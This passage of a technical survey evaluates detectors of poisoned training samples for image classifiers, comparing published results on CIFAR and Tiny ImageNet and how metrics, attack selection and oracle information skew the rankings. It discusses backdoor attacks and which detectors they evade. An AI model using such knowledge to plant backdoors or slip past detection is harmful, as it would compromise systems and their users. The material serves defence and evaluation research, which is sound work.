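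The hidden layers also never trained on the poisoned data, since only the last layer changed. The premise that the network learns the trigger as a feature was therefore false in every layer from which a detector could take representations. The test shows that Spectral Signatures can fail when a defender reuses a pretrained network, but it provides little evidence about networks trained from scratch. The attack grew weaker when more layers were retrained.

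### Nine detectors against twelve attacks

Yang and colleagues tested SCR and eight other detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with ten runs per setting. The other eight were SCAn, Beatrix, FLARE, AGPD, SPECTRE, CT, PSBD and SAM-Beatrix. PSBD measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a network trained with SAM. The study did not include Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures.

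SCR compares each image with a mixture of trusted images chosen to resemble it. For an image with representation *h*, it finds the weighted average of trusted representations from the same class that comes closest to *h*:

minimise ‖*h* − Σ *a*(*j*)*h*(*j*)‖² + *λ*‖*a*‖², with every *a*(*j*) ≥ 0 and Σ *a*(*j*) = 1.

Here *h*(*j*) is the representation of trusted image *j*, *a*(*j*) is its weight, and *λ* discourages the average from relying on very few images. The residual is the difference between *h* and the weighted average.

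The one-dimensional class has clean images at 1 to 10 and poisoned samples at 12 and 13. If the trusted images are at 2, 5 and 9 and *λ* is 0, a weighted average of them can match any value from 2 to 9 exactly. The clean images at 1 and 10 then have residuals of −1 and 1, and the poisoned samples have residuals of 3 and 4. A residual cut-off of 2 would separate the clean images from the poisoned samples, which 2-means failed to do.

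A large residual can also come from an unusual clean image, so SCR looks for a shift that many images share. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of one group centred on zero and another centred on an unknown shift *u*. A class is suspicious if its *u* is much longer than those of most other classes. In suspicious classes, SCR flags images whose residuals extend far enough in the direction of *u*, with a cut-off based on trusted images. When Yang and colleagues ignored direction and used only the length of the residual, average TPR fell from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100.

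The CIFAR-10 results follow, with the TPR in per cent and the global poisoning rate for each attack. A dash means that SCAn did not identify the target class.

| Attack | Rate | PSBD | SCAn | Beatrix | FLARE | AGPD | CT | SPECTRE | SAM-Beatrix | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100.0 | – | 62.4 | 7.0 | 70.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Blended | 1% | 91.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 72.8 | 100.0 |
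| BPP | 1% | 96.8 | – | 98.4 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 |
| FTrojan | 5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| SSBA | 5% | 100.0 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 0.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 80.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| WaNet | 5% | 99.0 | 90.0 | 58.4 | 1.4 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 53.6 | 63.7 | 99.9 |
| TaCT | 2% | 98.2 | – | 46.5 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 82.7 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 1% | 90.4 | – | 40.8 | 1.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 64.0 | 98.6 |
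| BAAT | 1% | 0.2 | – | 89.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| COMBAT | 5% | 14.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 37.5 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| LC | 1% | 95.8 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| SIG | 1% | 2.6 | – | 99.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average TPR | | 74.1 | 40.0 | 81.2 | 41.3 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 99.7 |
| Average FPR | | 19.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

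In the next table, the first number in each cell is for CIFAR-100 and the second for Tiny ImageNet.

| Attack | Rates | PSBD | SCAn | Beatrix | FLARE | AGPD | CT | SPECTRE | SAM-Beatrix | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5%, 1% | 100.0, 93.8 | 95.6, 99.8 | 26.5, 99.9 | 88.1, 100.0 | 1.5, 99.7 | 77.8, 100.0 | 82.8, 50.8 | 43.8, 99.8 | 99.4, 100.0 |
| Blended | 1%, 1% | 26.4, 83.4 | 99.6, 96.7 | 76.8, 48.1 | 92.0, 0.1 | 99.4, 0.0 | 100.0, 99.8 | 20.2, 50.8 | 85.2, 68.7 | 100.0, 100.0 |
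| BPP | 1%, 1% | 97.8, 96.6 | 98.8, 99.8 | 2.6, 99.9 | 94.0, 99.4 | 94.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 99.1 | 93.0, 82.0 | 93.5, 97.8 | 100.0, 100.0 |
| FTrojan | 5%, 5% | 99.9, 100.0 | 99.8, 100.0 | 99.2, 100.0 | 99.9, 99.7 | 0.0, 99.8 | 0.0, 100.0 | 81.7, 90.7 | 99.2, 100.0 | 100.0, 100.0 |
| SSBA | 5%, 1% | 100.0, 86.7 | 99.6, 97.1 | 6.3, 87.9 | 100.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 88.0, 100.0 | 82.9, 67.6 | 71.2, 84.7 | 100.0, 99.9 |
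| WaNet | 1%, 1% | 56.4, 4.3 | 99.8, 98.2 | 14.4, 5.8 | 0.0, 0.1 | 100.0, 83.4 | 0.0, 99.6 | 27.2, 67.9 | 32.2, 51.0 | 99.6, 99.7 |
| TaCT | 0.5%, 0.2% | 2.8, 9.0 | –, – | 3.2, 35.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 98.0 | 95.2, 99.5 | 85.2, 89.0 | 17.6, 79.0 | 100.0, 100.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 1%, 0.3% | 9.6, 3.0 | –, – | 13.6, 7.0 | 0.2, 0.0 | 94.2, 97.7 | 98.6, 85.0 | 17.2, 56.0 | 78.6, 29.3 | 99.8, 98.7 |
| BAAT | 0.1%, 0.25% | 0.0, 0.4 | –, – | 94.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 96.8 | 98.0, 0.0 | 100.0, 40.4 | 98.0, 90.0 | 100.0, 100.0 |
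| Average TPR | | 54.8, 53.0 | 65.9, 65.7 | 37.4, 53.7 | 52.7, 33.3 | 43.3, 63.9 | 62.0, 87.0 | 65.6, 66.1 | 68.8, 77.8 | 99.9, 99.8 |
| Average FPR | | 2.5, 4.1 | 0.0, 0.0 | 3.7, 10.6 | 1.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 15.8 | 1.3, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.3 | 5.1, 5.0 | 0.4, 0.2 |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every setting, while every other detector fell below 80% on at least one attack in each dataset. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend was the hardest attack for the other eight, and only three of them found at least 80% of its poisoned samples. Seven of the eight reached 80% on Blended, FTrojan and SSBA, but only four did on BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack.

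### Why one detector succeeds and fails

At the same 1% rate on CIFAR-10, FLARE detected 97.8% of Blended samples but only 7.0% of BadNets samples. Qi and colleagues measured a much higher silhouette score for BadNets, so weaker separation in the last hidden layer probably doesn't explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet, FLARE instead detected every BadNets sample and 0.1% of Blended samples. *FLARE* originally reported a TPR close to 100% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at rates from 2% to 10%, but those tests did not include the 1% rate at which the detector later failed.

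SCAn did not identify the target class for seven of the CIFAR-10 attacks, including TaCT, the kind of attack that Tang and colleagues designed it to detect. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, SCAn found every TaCT sample even though there were far fewer poisoned images. One possible reason for the failures on CIFAR-10 is the small number of trusted images, which SCAn uses to estimate a covariance matrix. Thirty images per class gives 300 on CIFAR-10 but 3,000 on CIFAR-100, where SCAn identified the target class for six of nine attacks.

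The poisoning rate is another possible reason, because it varied between attacks. On CIFAR-10, SCAn identified the target class in all four attacks at 5%, but in only one of the eight at 1% or 2%. The table therefore can't show whether SCAn has more trouble with BadNets than with FTrojan, or just with lower poisoning rates.

Some high scores also reflect the size of the poisoned group. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, and the published rates imply that it flagged about that many images. At a 5% rate on CIFAR-100, 2,500 of the roughly 3,000 images in the target class are poisoned, so flagging 2,500 at random would catch about 83% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE did no better than chance in the three dirty-label attacks at that rate, catching between 81.7% and 82.9%.

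The same arithmetic suggests a misprint in the paper's false positive rate for SPECTRE against COMBAT on CIFAR-10. The reported rate of 32.90% would mean about 15,600 wrongly flagged images. At 3.29%, SPECTRE would flag 2,500 images in total, exactly the number of poisoned samples, and its average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 would be 0.6% instead of 3.1%.

### How the selection changes the ranking

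Each average depends on which attacks go into it. For the eight other detectors on CIFAR-10, separate averages for dirty-label and clean-label attacks give these TPRs:

| Detector | Eight dirty-label attacks | Four clean-label attacks | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 97.0% | 28.2% | 74.1% |
| AGPD | 94.3% | 25.0% | 71.2% |
| SPECTRE | 87.1% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 79.6% | 90.3% | 83.2% |
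| Beatrix | 73.8% | 95.9% | 81.2% |
| CT | 71.6% | 97.6% | 80.3% |
| SCAn | 47.8% | 24.4% | 40.0% |
| FLARE | 37.2% | 49.3% | 41.3% |

Of the eight detectors, PSBD performs best on dirty-label attacks, CT on clean-label attacks and SPECTRE on the full set. Adding five more clean-label attacks would move CT just above SPECTRE on the full set if the new ones gave similar results.

SCR comes first in all three columns, with at least 99.6%. But Yang and colleagues developed SCR and also chose the attacks, the rates and the settings of the other detectors. All twelve attacks have a single target class, which suits SCR because it looks for classes that stand out from the rest. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

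The attacks in *FLARE* favour a different method. Of its 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, 14 are all-to-all or untargeted (the attacker gives poisoned samples random wrong labels). FLARE found at least 80% of the poisoned samples in every attack, while CT found all of them in the BadNets attack with a single target class but only 4.1% in the all-to-all version. Each paper reports a near-perfect average for its own detector, on attacks that fit that detector's assumptions.

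### The 80% rule

The main comparison by Yang and colleagues includes only attacks with an attack success rate above 80%. This excludes attacks that planted no backdoor, but it also changes the mix of attacks across datasets, because three of the four clean-label attacks missed the threshold on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. AGPD's published average true positive rate falls from 71.2% on CIFAR-10 to 43.3% on CIFAR-100. Over the nine attacks common to both datasets, it falls from 83.8% to 43.3%, so the published averages understate the decline.

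The rule also excludes attacks that could do harm. The Hidden Trigger attack succeeded on about 56% of images from the source class. An attacker who could submit three such images would have a 92% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes were independent.

Weak attacks can also be the hardest to detect, because the same changes can lower both the ASR and the separation. Qi and colleagues varied the number of cover samples in Adap-Blend and kept the 150 poisoned samples fixed:

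| Cover samples | ASR | Share of poisoned samples SPECTRE found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 to 450 (five settings) | 70.4% to 56.5% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE found an average of 15.7% of the poisoned samples over all ten settings. The 80% rule would leave only the first three settings and raise this average to 49.9%, because it would remove the seven settings in which SPECTRE missed almost all the poisoned samples.

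Experimenters can instead raise the poisoning rate until the attack passes the threshold, but a higher rate may make the attack easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE detected 83.4% of the 500 Adap-Blend samples in Yang and colleagues' test, compared with 6.9% of the 150 in Qi and colleagues' main test. Part of the difference may be because SPECTRE had to identify the target class itself in Qi and colleagues' test.

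A fixed threshold can also admit attacks whose poisoned samples barely raised the ASR. In *FLARE*, an untargeted version of Blended had an ASR of 80.8% on CIFAR-10, enough to pass. But the same trigger had an ASR of 69.6% on a network trained on clean data, probably because the blended pattern made the images harder to recognise. Poisoning therefore raised the ASR by only about 11 percentage points. Requiring a clear increase over a network trained on clean data would better test whether the attack planted a backdoor, and it would keep attacks that work only half the time.

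## Metrics for separating poisoned from clean samples

Poisoned samples usually make up a small part of a training set, which makes several familiar metrics misleading. A detector can reach 99% accuracy without finding any poisoned samples, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can discard more clean images than poisoned ones.

### Metrics for a yes-or-no output

When a detector gives a verdict on every image, four counts describe the result. They form a confusion matrix. In the bird example, the detector flagged 600 of 50,000 images, and 480 of those were poisoned:

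| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 480 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Clean | 120 false positives (FP) | 49,380 true negatives (TN) | 49,500 |

The usual metrics combine these counts in different ways:

| Metric | Formula | Bird example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 96.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.24% |
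| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80.0% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20.0% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.96% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 99.72% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 87.3% |

A high true positive rate (TPR) means little without the false positive rate (FPR). On imbalanced MNIST, Lin and colleagues report that the SCALE-UP detector flagged 100% of the poisoned samples at an imbalance ratio of 100, but also 84.3% of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 84% of the poisoned samples.

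When few images are poisoned, a detector can have high accuracy without flagging any of them. In the bird example, a detector that flags nothing classifies all 49,500 clean images correctly and misses all 500 poisoned ones, for an accuracy of 99%. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports accuracy together with precision, recall and F1, at poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 15%. Flagging nothing at those rates would give accuracies of 95, 90 and 85%.

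F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, which is why *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses it. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a defender may care more about one than the other. In *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, two older detectors had nearly perfect precision but typically missed 20 to 25% of the poisoned images. The paper argues that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than wrongly flagging a few clean ones.

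### The base-rate problem

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SCR found 98.20% of the poisoned samples in the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.02% of the clean ones. With 500 poisoned samples and 49,500 clean ones, SCR flagged about 491 poisoned samples and 505 clean ones, a precision of 49%.

Applying the same calculation to the other detectors changes their ranking. The published rates are averages over ten runs, so the counts are approximate. SCAn is missing because it did not identify the target class.

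| Detector | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100.0% | 11.31% | 500 | 5,598 | 8% | 15% | 88.8% |
| SCR | 98.2% | 1.02% | 491 | 505 | 49% | 66% | 99.0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6% | 5.01% | 483 | 2,480 | 16% | 28% | 95.0% |
| CT | 95.2% | 4.00% | 476 | 1,980 | 19% | 32% | 96.0% |
| SPECTRE | 94.8% | 0.05% | 474 | 25 | 95% | 95% | 99.9% |
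| AGPD | 70.8% | 0.00% | 354 | 2 or fewer | over 99% | 83% | 99.7% |
| Beatrix | 62.4% | 3.92% | 312 | 1,940 | 14% | 23% | 95.7% |
| FLARE | 7.0% | 0.20% | 35 | 99 | 26% | 11% | 98.9% |

PSBD has the highest TPR, AGPD the highest precision and SPECTRE the highest F1, although SPECTRE had the advantage of being given the target class and the number of poisoned samples. SCR and FLARE have nearly the same accuracy, even though SCR found 491 poisoned samples and FLARE found only 35. SCR's accuracy of 98.97% is slightly below the 99% that a detector would get by flagging nothing.

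The overall FPR also doesn't show how false positives are distributed across classes. If SCR marked only the target class as suspicious, all 505 false positives came from that class's 5,000 clean images, and the class lost about 10% of them.

If *π* is the global poisoning rate, then

precision = *π* · TPR / ( *π* · TPR + (1 − *π*) · FPR ).

A detector that kept SCR's TPR and FPR from the BadNets test would have these precisions at other rates:

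| Global poisoning rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8.8% | 32.6% | 49.3% | 83.5% | 91.5% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, a detector that finds all 500 poisoned samples can wrongly flag at most 55 clean ones to keep its precision above 90%, which is a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.11%. Some detectors set their cut-off for a much higher FPR. *TED-LaST* (2025), which reports precision and F1 as its main metrics, sets its cut-off for an FPR of 5% and describes this as acceptable in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned samples, a detector with that FPR would wrongly flag 2,475 clean samples, and its precision would be at most 17%.

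Precision and F1 are comparable only between test sets with the same share of poisoned samples. Against the Blended attack, Beatrix had a TPR of 96.2% and an FPR of 4.74%. These rates give an F1 of 29% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but would give 96% on a test set that was half poisoned.

### What an extra detection costs

Yang and colleagues highlight the detector with the highest TPR for each attack. Under this rule, SCR beats FLARE on the Blended attack, 100% to 97.8%. But SCR's FPR was 1.12%, while FLARE's rounded to 0.00%. SCR found all 500 poisoned samples but wrongly flagged about 554 clean ones, giving a precision of 47%. FLARE found 489 and wrongly flagged at most two, giving a precision above 99%.

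SCR therefore found 11 more poisoned samples and discarded about 550 more clean ones, or 50 for each extra detection. This trade-off is worthwhile only if 11 poisoned samples can keep the backdoor working. They probably can't in this case, but that can't be determined from TPR or precision. In the BadNets test, SCR found 137 more poisoned samples than AGPD and discarded fewer than four extra clean images for each, a much better trade-off.

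### The precision limit of the removal rule

Spectral Signatures removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples from each class, which limits its precision however well it ranks the samples. If a defender correctly assumes 500 poisoned samples, precision can't exceed 67% (500 of 750 images) when the defender filters only the target class, or 7% (500 of 7,500) when the defender filters all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The FPR is at least 0.5% in the first case and 14.1% in the second.

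Tran and colleagues report how many poisoned images remain after removal. This is reasonable for a method that deliberately removes too many images, but it doesn't show how many clean images the method removes. If no poisoned images remain, recall is 100% whether the defender filtered one class or ten, although filtering ten removes more clean images.

The limit also makes it hard to compare published results for SPECTRE, which uses the same factor of 1.5. SPECTRE reached 95% precision in the BadNets test only because Yang and colleagues set it to flag about 500 images. With the original factor, the same ranking could have reached at most 67%.

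### Metrics for a ranking

Some metrics need a score for each image instead of a clean-or-poisoned label. These metrics can be calculated by hand for the one-dimensional class used earlier, which has clean images at 1 to 10 and poisoned images at 12 and 13. Spectral Signatures ranks the image at 13 first, then those at 1, 12 and 2, followed by the other clean images.

Of the 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean sample, only one is in the wrong order (the clean sample at 1 ranks above the poisoned sample at 12), so the AUROC is 0.95. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each poisoned sample's rank. The poisoned sample at 13 ranks first, where precision is 1, and the one at 12 ranks third, where precision is 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83.

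Recall at a fixed number of flags, or top-*k* recall, is the share of all poisoned samples that are among the *k* highest-scoring samples. It is 50% here with *k* = 2 and 100% with *k* = 3. Experimenters often set *k* to the true number of poisoned samples, which makes recall equal to precision. Tamang calls this an oracle budget, because a real defender doesn't know that number.

Another option is the FPR at a fixed TPR. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which studies poisoned image-text pairs, reports the FPR at 100% TPR, which is 10% in the one-dimensional class. This metric depends entirely on the lowest-ranked poisoned sample. If 499 of 500 poisoned samples outranked every clean image and the last outranked only half of them, the FPR at 100% TPR would be 50%, while the FPR at 95% TPR would be 0% and the AUROC 0.999. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*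 (2025) reports the FPR at 95% TPR but prefers AUROC, because a defender would struggle to set a cut-off that achieves exactly 95% TPR.

Calculating F1 requires verdicts, but choosing a cut-off turns a ranking into verdicts. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) reports the highest F1 over all possible cut-offs. In the one-dimensional class, the highest F1 is 80%, reached by flagging three images. Flagging two would give 50%. Finding the best cut-off requires knowing which images are poisoned, so the highest F1 is an upper limit on what a defender could achieve.

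Verdicts can also be treated as a ranking in which all flagged images tie for first place and all others tie for last. If ties count as half, the AUROC is

(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

Tamang reports TPR for clustering but AUROC for the combined score, and so draws no conclusion about which is better. On PneumoniaMNIST at a 10% poisoning rate, clustering had an average TPR of 99.5% and no false positives, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so combining the two detectors brought no measurable gain over clustering alone.

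### A high AUROC with a low average precision

In one of Tamang's PneumoniaMNIST runs at a 5% poisoning rate, the spectral detector had an AUROC of 0.941, which the software's automatic report labels "excellent". The detector's average precision was only 0.312. A defender who flagged the 235 highest-scoring images would have caught 73 of the 235 poisoned ones.

The percentile ranks explain both figures. The target class had 1,449 images, including the 235 poisoned ones. A perfect ranking within that class puts the poisoned samples in its top 16.2%. The other class had 3,259 clean images, with about 529 in its own top 16.2%. The combined list therefore starts with 235 poisoned and about 529 clean samples, evenly mixed, so precision is about 31% at any cut-off in that part of the list.

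AUROC is still high because it compares each poisoned sample with all 4,473 clean images. On average, only about 264 of them (5.9%) outrank a given poisoned sample.

The low average precision therefore correctly indicates that a defender who flags images from the top of the combined list will flag many clean ones. Within the target class, however, the ranking was nearly perfect, as the earlier calculation showed.

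### AUROC or average precision

Researchers often recommend average precision, also known as AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), when one group is much smaller than the other. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that the ROC plots that AUROC summarizes can mislead on such data because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of clean samples that a detector leaves alone. SCR's specificity of 98.98% in the BadNets test sounds nearly perfect, but half of the samples it flagged were clean.

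McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general recommendation. They show that the two metrics differ in how they weight false positives:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) · mean of [ FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*) ].

Both means are over the scores *t* of the poisoned samples, and *F*(*t*) is the share of all images that score at least *t*. In the one-dimensional class, the FPR is 0 at the first poisoned sample's score. At the second's score, the FPR is 0.1 and *F* is 3/12. The formulas give 0.95 and 0.83, as before. Dividing by *F*(*t*) makes false positives near the top of the list count more.

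Correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down. With 500 poisoned samples, swapping a clean image in first place with a poisoned one in second raises average precision by 0.001. Swapping a clean image in place 1,000 with the 400th poisoned sample in place 1,001 raises it by less than a thousandth as much. AUROC rises equally in both cases.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, not on how rare the positives are. If missing a poisoned sample is the more harmful error, the metric should improve most when the lowest-ranked poisoned samples move up. AUPRC improves most when the highest-ranked ones move up, so it suits a defender who will inspect only the top of the list. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a cut-off will work, as the PneumoniaMNIST run shows.

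Tuning a detector by AUPRC may also favour the heavily poisoned class when an attacker poisons one target class heavily and another lightly. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly chose the changes that raised overall AUPRC most. The ranking improved mainly in the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse in the other group.

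The disagreement matters only for some pairs of detectors. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one detector has the higher TPR at every FPR, both metrics rank it higher. They can disagree when one detector is better at low FPRs and the other at high ones, and AUPRC then favours the first. The paper also warns that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are few and one group is rare, as is often the case in tests with only about 100 poisoned images.

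### Metrics on clean data

A test on unpoisoned data has no positives, so TPR, AUROC, average precision and top-*k* recall are undefined. FPR and accuracy are still defined. Precision and F1 are 0 if the detector flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing.

Tamang's five unpoisoned CIFAR-10 runs show how confusing these metrics can be when no images are poisoned. Clustering flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. The rule that requires both detectors to agree had a precision of 0 in the first two runs and an undefined precision in the rest. Averaging the defined values gives 0 and leaves out the three runs in which the rule correctly flagged nothing. Clustering's average FPR of 1.3% is more informative, but it describes none of the five runs, since the rate was at least 3% in two runs and zero in the others.

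Precision can be undefined even when a detector misses poisoned samples. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the agreement rule again flagged nothing, so its precision was undefined, but this time it missed 5,000 poisoned samples.

### Averages across attacks

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SCAn has an average TPR of 39.99% on CIFAR-10. This average measures the complete detector, so it includes a TPR of zero for each of the seven attacks where SCAn missed the target class. Over the other five attacks, where it found the right class, the average is 95.97%.

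SCAn's average FPR is 0.00%, so the missed classes add no false positives. This is correct if SCAn reported no class as contaminated in those cases, but if it reported the wrong class, the average leaves out the clean images it flagged. AGPD's average, by contrast, includes its 15.69% FPR in the LC attack, where it also missed every poisoned sample.

Yang and colleagues give each attack equal weight, although the number of poisoned samples ranges from 500 to 2,500. Other summaries of the same CIFAR-10 results put the eight older detectors in a different order:

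| Detector | Mean TPR | Median TPR | All poisoned samples pooled | Lowest TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 86.0% | 95.0% | 75.5% | 37.5% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 63.7% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% | 92.1% | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| CT | 80.3% | 97.5% | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| PSBD | 74.1% | 96.3% | 77.2% | 0.2% |
| AGPD | 71.2% | 97.0% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| FLARE | 41.3% | 4.5% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 40.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 0.0% |

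SCR leads on all four measures, with a lowest TPR of 98.2%. Among the other detectors, SPECTRE has the highest mean TPR, CT has the highest median and pooled TPR, and SAM-Beatrix has the highest minimum. Pooling gives more weight to attacks with a 5% poisoning rate, in which SCAn always found the target class. An attacker who knows the detector will choose an attack that it misses, so the lowest TPR is more relevant to security than any average, though it depends heavily on which attacks the experimenters included.

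### One name, two rates

Papers can define the same metric differently. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) defines "FPR" as the share of flagged samples that are clean. This is the false discovery rate, or one minus precision. In the bird example it is 20%, whereas the usual FPR is 0.24%. SCR's usual FPR of 1.02% in the BadNets test would be 51% under the paper's definition.

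The same paper proposes negative predictive value, the share of unflagged samples that are clean, as a better indicator than recall of the ASR after retraining. This metric should also be reported with the poisoning rate, because at a 1% rate a detector that flags nothing already scores 99%. For a fixed poisoning rate and number of flags, negative predictive value increases with recall, so both metrics rank detectors in the same order.

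### Which metric answers which question

A detector with low precision and recall can still be useful for some purposes. The 300 worst-fitting images in Turner and colleagues' ranking gave a precision of 7% and a recall of 20%, which is far too low for cleaning the dataset but enough to alert a human inspector.

| A defender's question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How many poisoned samples will stay in the training set? | number of false negatives, or TPR with the number of poisoned samples |
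| How many clean images will be lost? | number of false positives, in total and in each class |
| How much of an inspector's time will go on false alarms? | precision at the number of images the inspector can check |
| Do the scores separate the two groups, before anyone sets a cut-off? | AUROC, within the target class and over the whole dataset |
| Are the highest-scoring images mostly poisoned? | average precision, with the poisoning rate |
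| What happens if nobody has poisoned the data? | number of images flagged in each clean run |
| What if the attacker knows which detector is in use? | lowest TPR over the attacks tested |
| Will the backdoor be gone? | none of these; it takes the ASR after retraining |

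## What each detector is told and how runs are made comparable

Experimenters often give a detector oracle information, meaning facts that a real defender would lack. Many detectors leave a step to the user, and the easiest way to complete it in an experiment is to use the ground truth. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, for example, need an assumed number of poisoned samples, and experimenters usually supply the true number.

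Other tests give the detector the target class. Saha and colleagues did this when they ran Spectral Signatures on their Hidden Trigger attack, and they acknowledge that it favours the defence. *PiDAn* (2022), which presents another detector, tests Activation Clustering in two steps. It first measures how well the method finds the infected classes, then how well it separates the samples within them if the first step has succeeded. This shows which step fails, but the second set of scores applies only to a defender who already knows which classes to clean.

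| Information | Step it replaces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| number of poisoned samples | choosing a cut-off | SPECTRE, in its original tests |
| target class | deciding which classes to filter | Spectral Signatures, in the test by Saha and colleagues |
| which cluster is poisoned | the decision rule | Activation Clustering, in the tests by Hayase and colleagues |
| trusted images | learning what clean samples look like | Beatrix, SCAn and AGPD, in most tests |

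### An oracle for Activation Clustering

Hayase and colleagues used Activation Clustering as a baseline for SPECTRE. To avoid choosing among its decision rules, they used an oracle that always picks the cluster with the larger share of poisoned images. They also wanted every detector to remove the same number of images, 1.5 times the number poisoned, but 2-means doesn't let the user set cluster sizes. They therefore ran the clustering repeatedly, drawing one random image from the oracle's cluster each time, until they had enough.

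The results for the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 allow a rough estimate of what the oracle's cluster contained:

| Poisoned samples | Images drawn | Poisoned among them | Poisoned share of the draw | Poisoned share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 750 | 375 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 250 | 375 | 54 | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| 125 | 188 | 11 | 5.9% | 2.4% |

With 500 poisoned samples, half of the randomly drawn images were poisoned, so about half of the cluster probably was too. The cluster could have held all 500 poisoned samples and 500 clean ones. Deleting the whole cluster, as Activation Clustering normally does, would then have removed all the poisoned samples, while the random draw removed only 375. With 250 poisoned samples, the cluster could have held all of them among about 1,700 images, but the published count of poisoned samples removed by the draw is 54.

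The oracle therefore helped the baseline, but the random draw hindered it. Hayase and colleagues argue that a method with this oracle should do at least as well as one with any other rule for choosing a cluster. Their argument holds for the choice of cluster but doesn't account for the random draw. A perfect clustering would even prevent the procedure from finishing, because it would run out of samples after drawing all 500 poisoned ones and never reach 750. Hayase and colleagues mention that the procedure might never end, although it always did in their experiments.

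The draw matters less for the smallest attack, which has 125 poisoned samples. A cluster that is only 6% poisoned would be of little use to a defender under any rule, so the conclusion that clustering fails at this size still holds.

### SPECTRE with the class and the count

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, a setting they call semi-oracle, which kept it from filtering the wrong class. But their version apparently flagged only as many images as there were poisoned samples, while the original flagged 1.5 times as many.

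The lower cut-off greatly reduced SPECTRE's TPR on Tiny ImageNet. At a global poisoning rate of 1%, the target class holds 1,000 poisoned samples and 500 clean ones. The original rule would remove 1,500 images, which is the entire class, for a TPR of 100%. With the lower cut-off, SPECTRE caught 508 of the 1,000 Blended samples and still removed all but about eight of the clean images in the target class.

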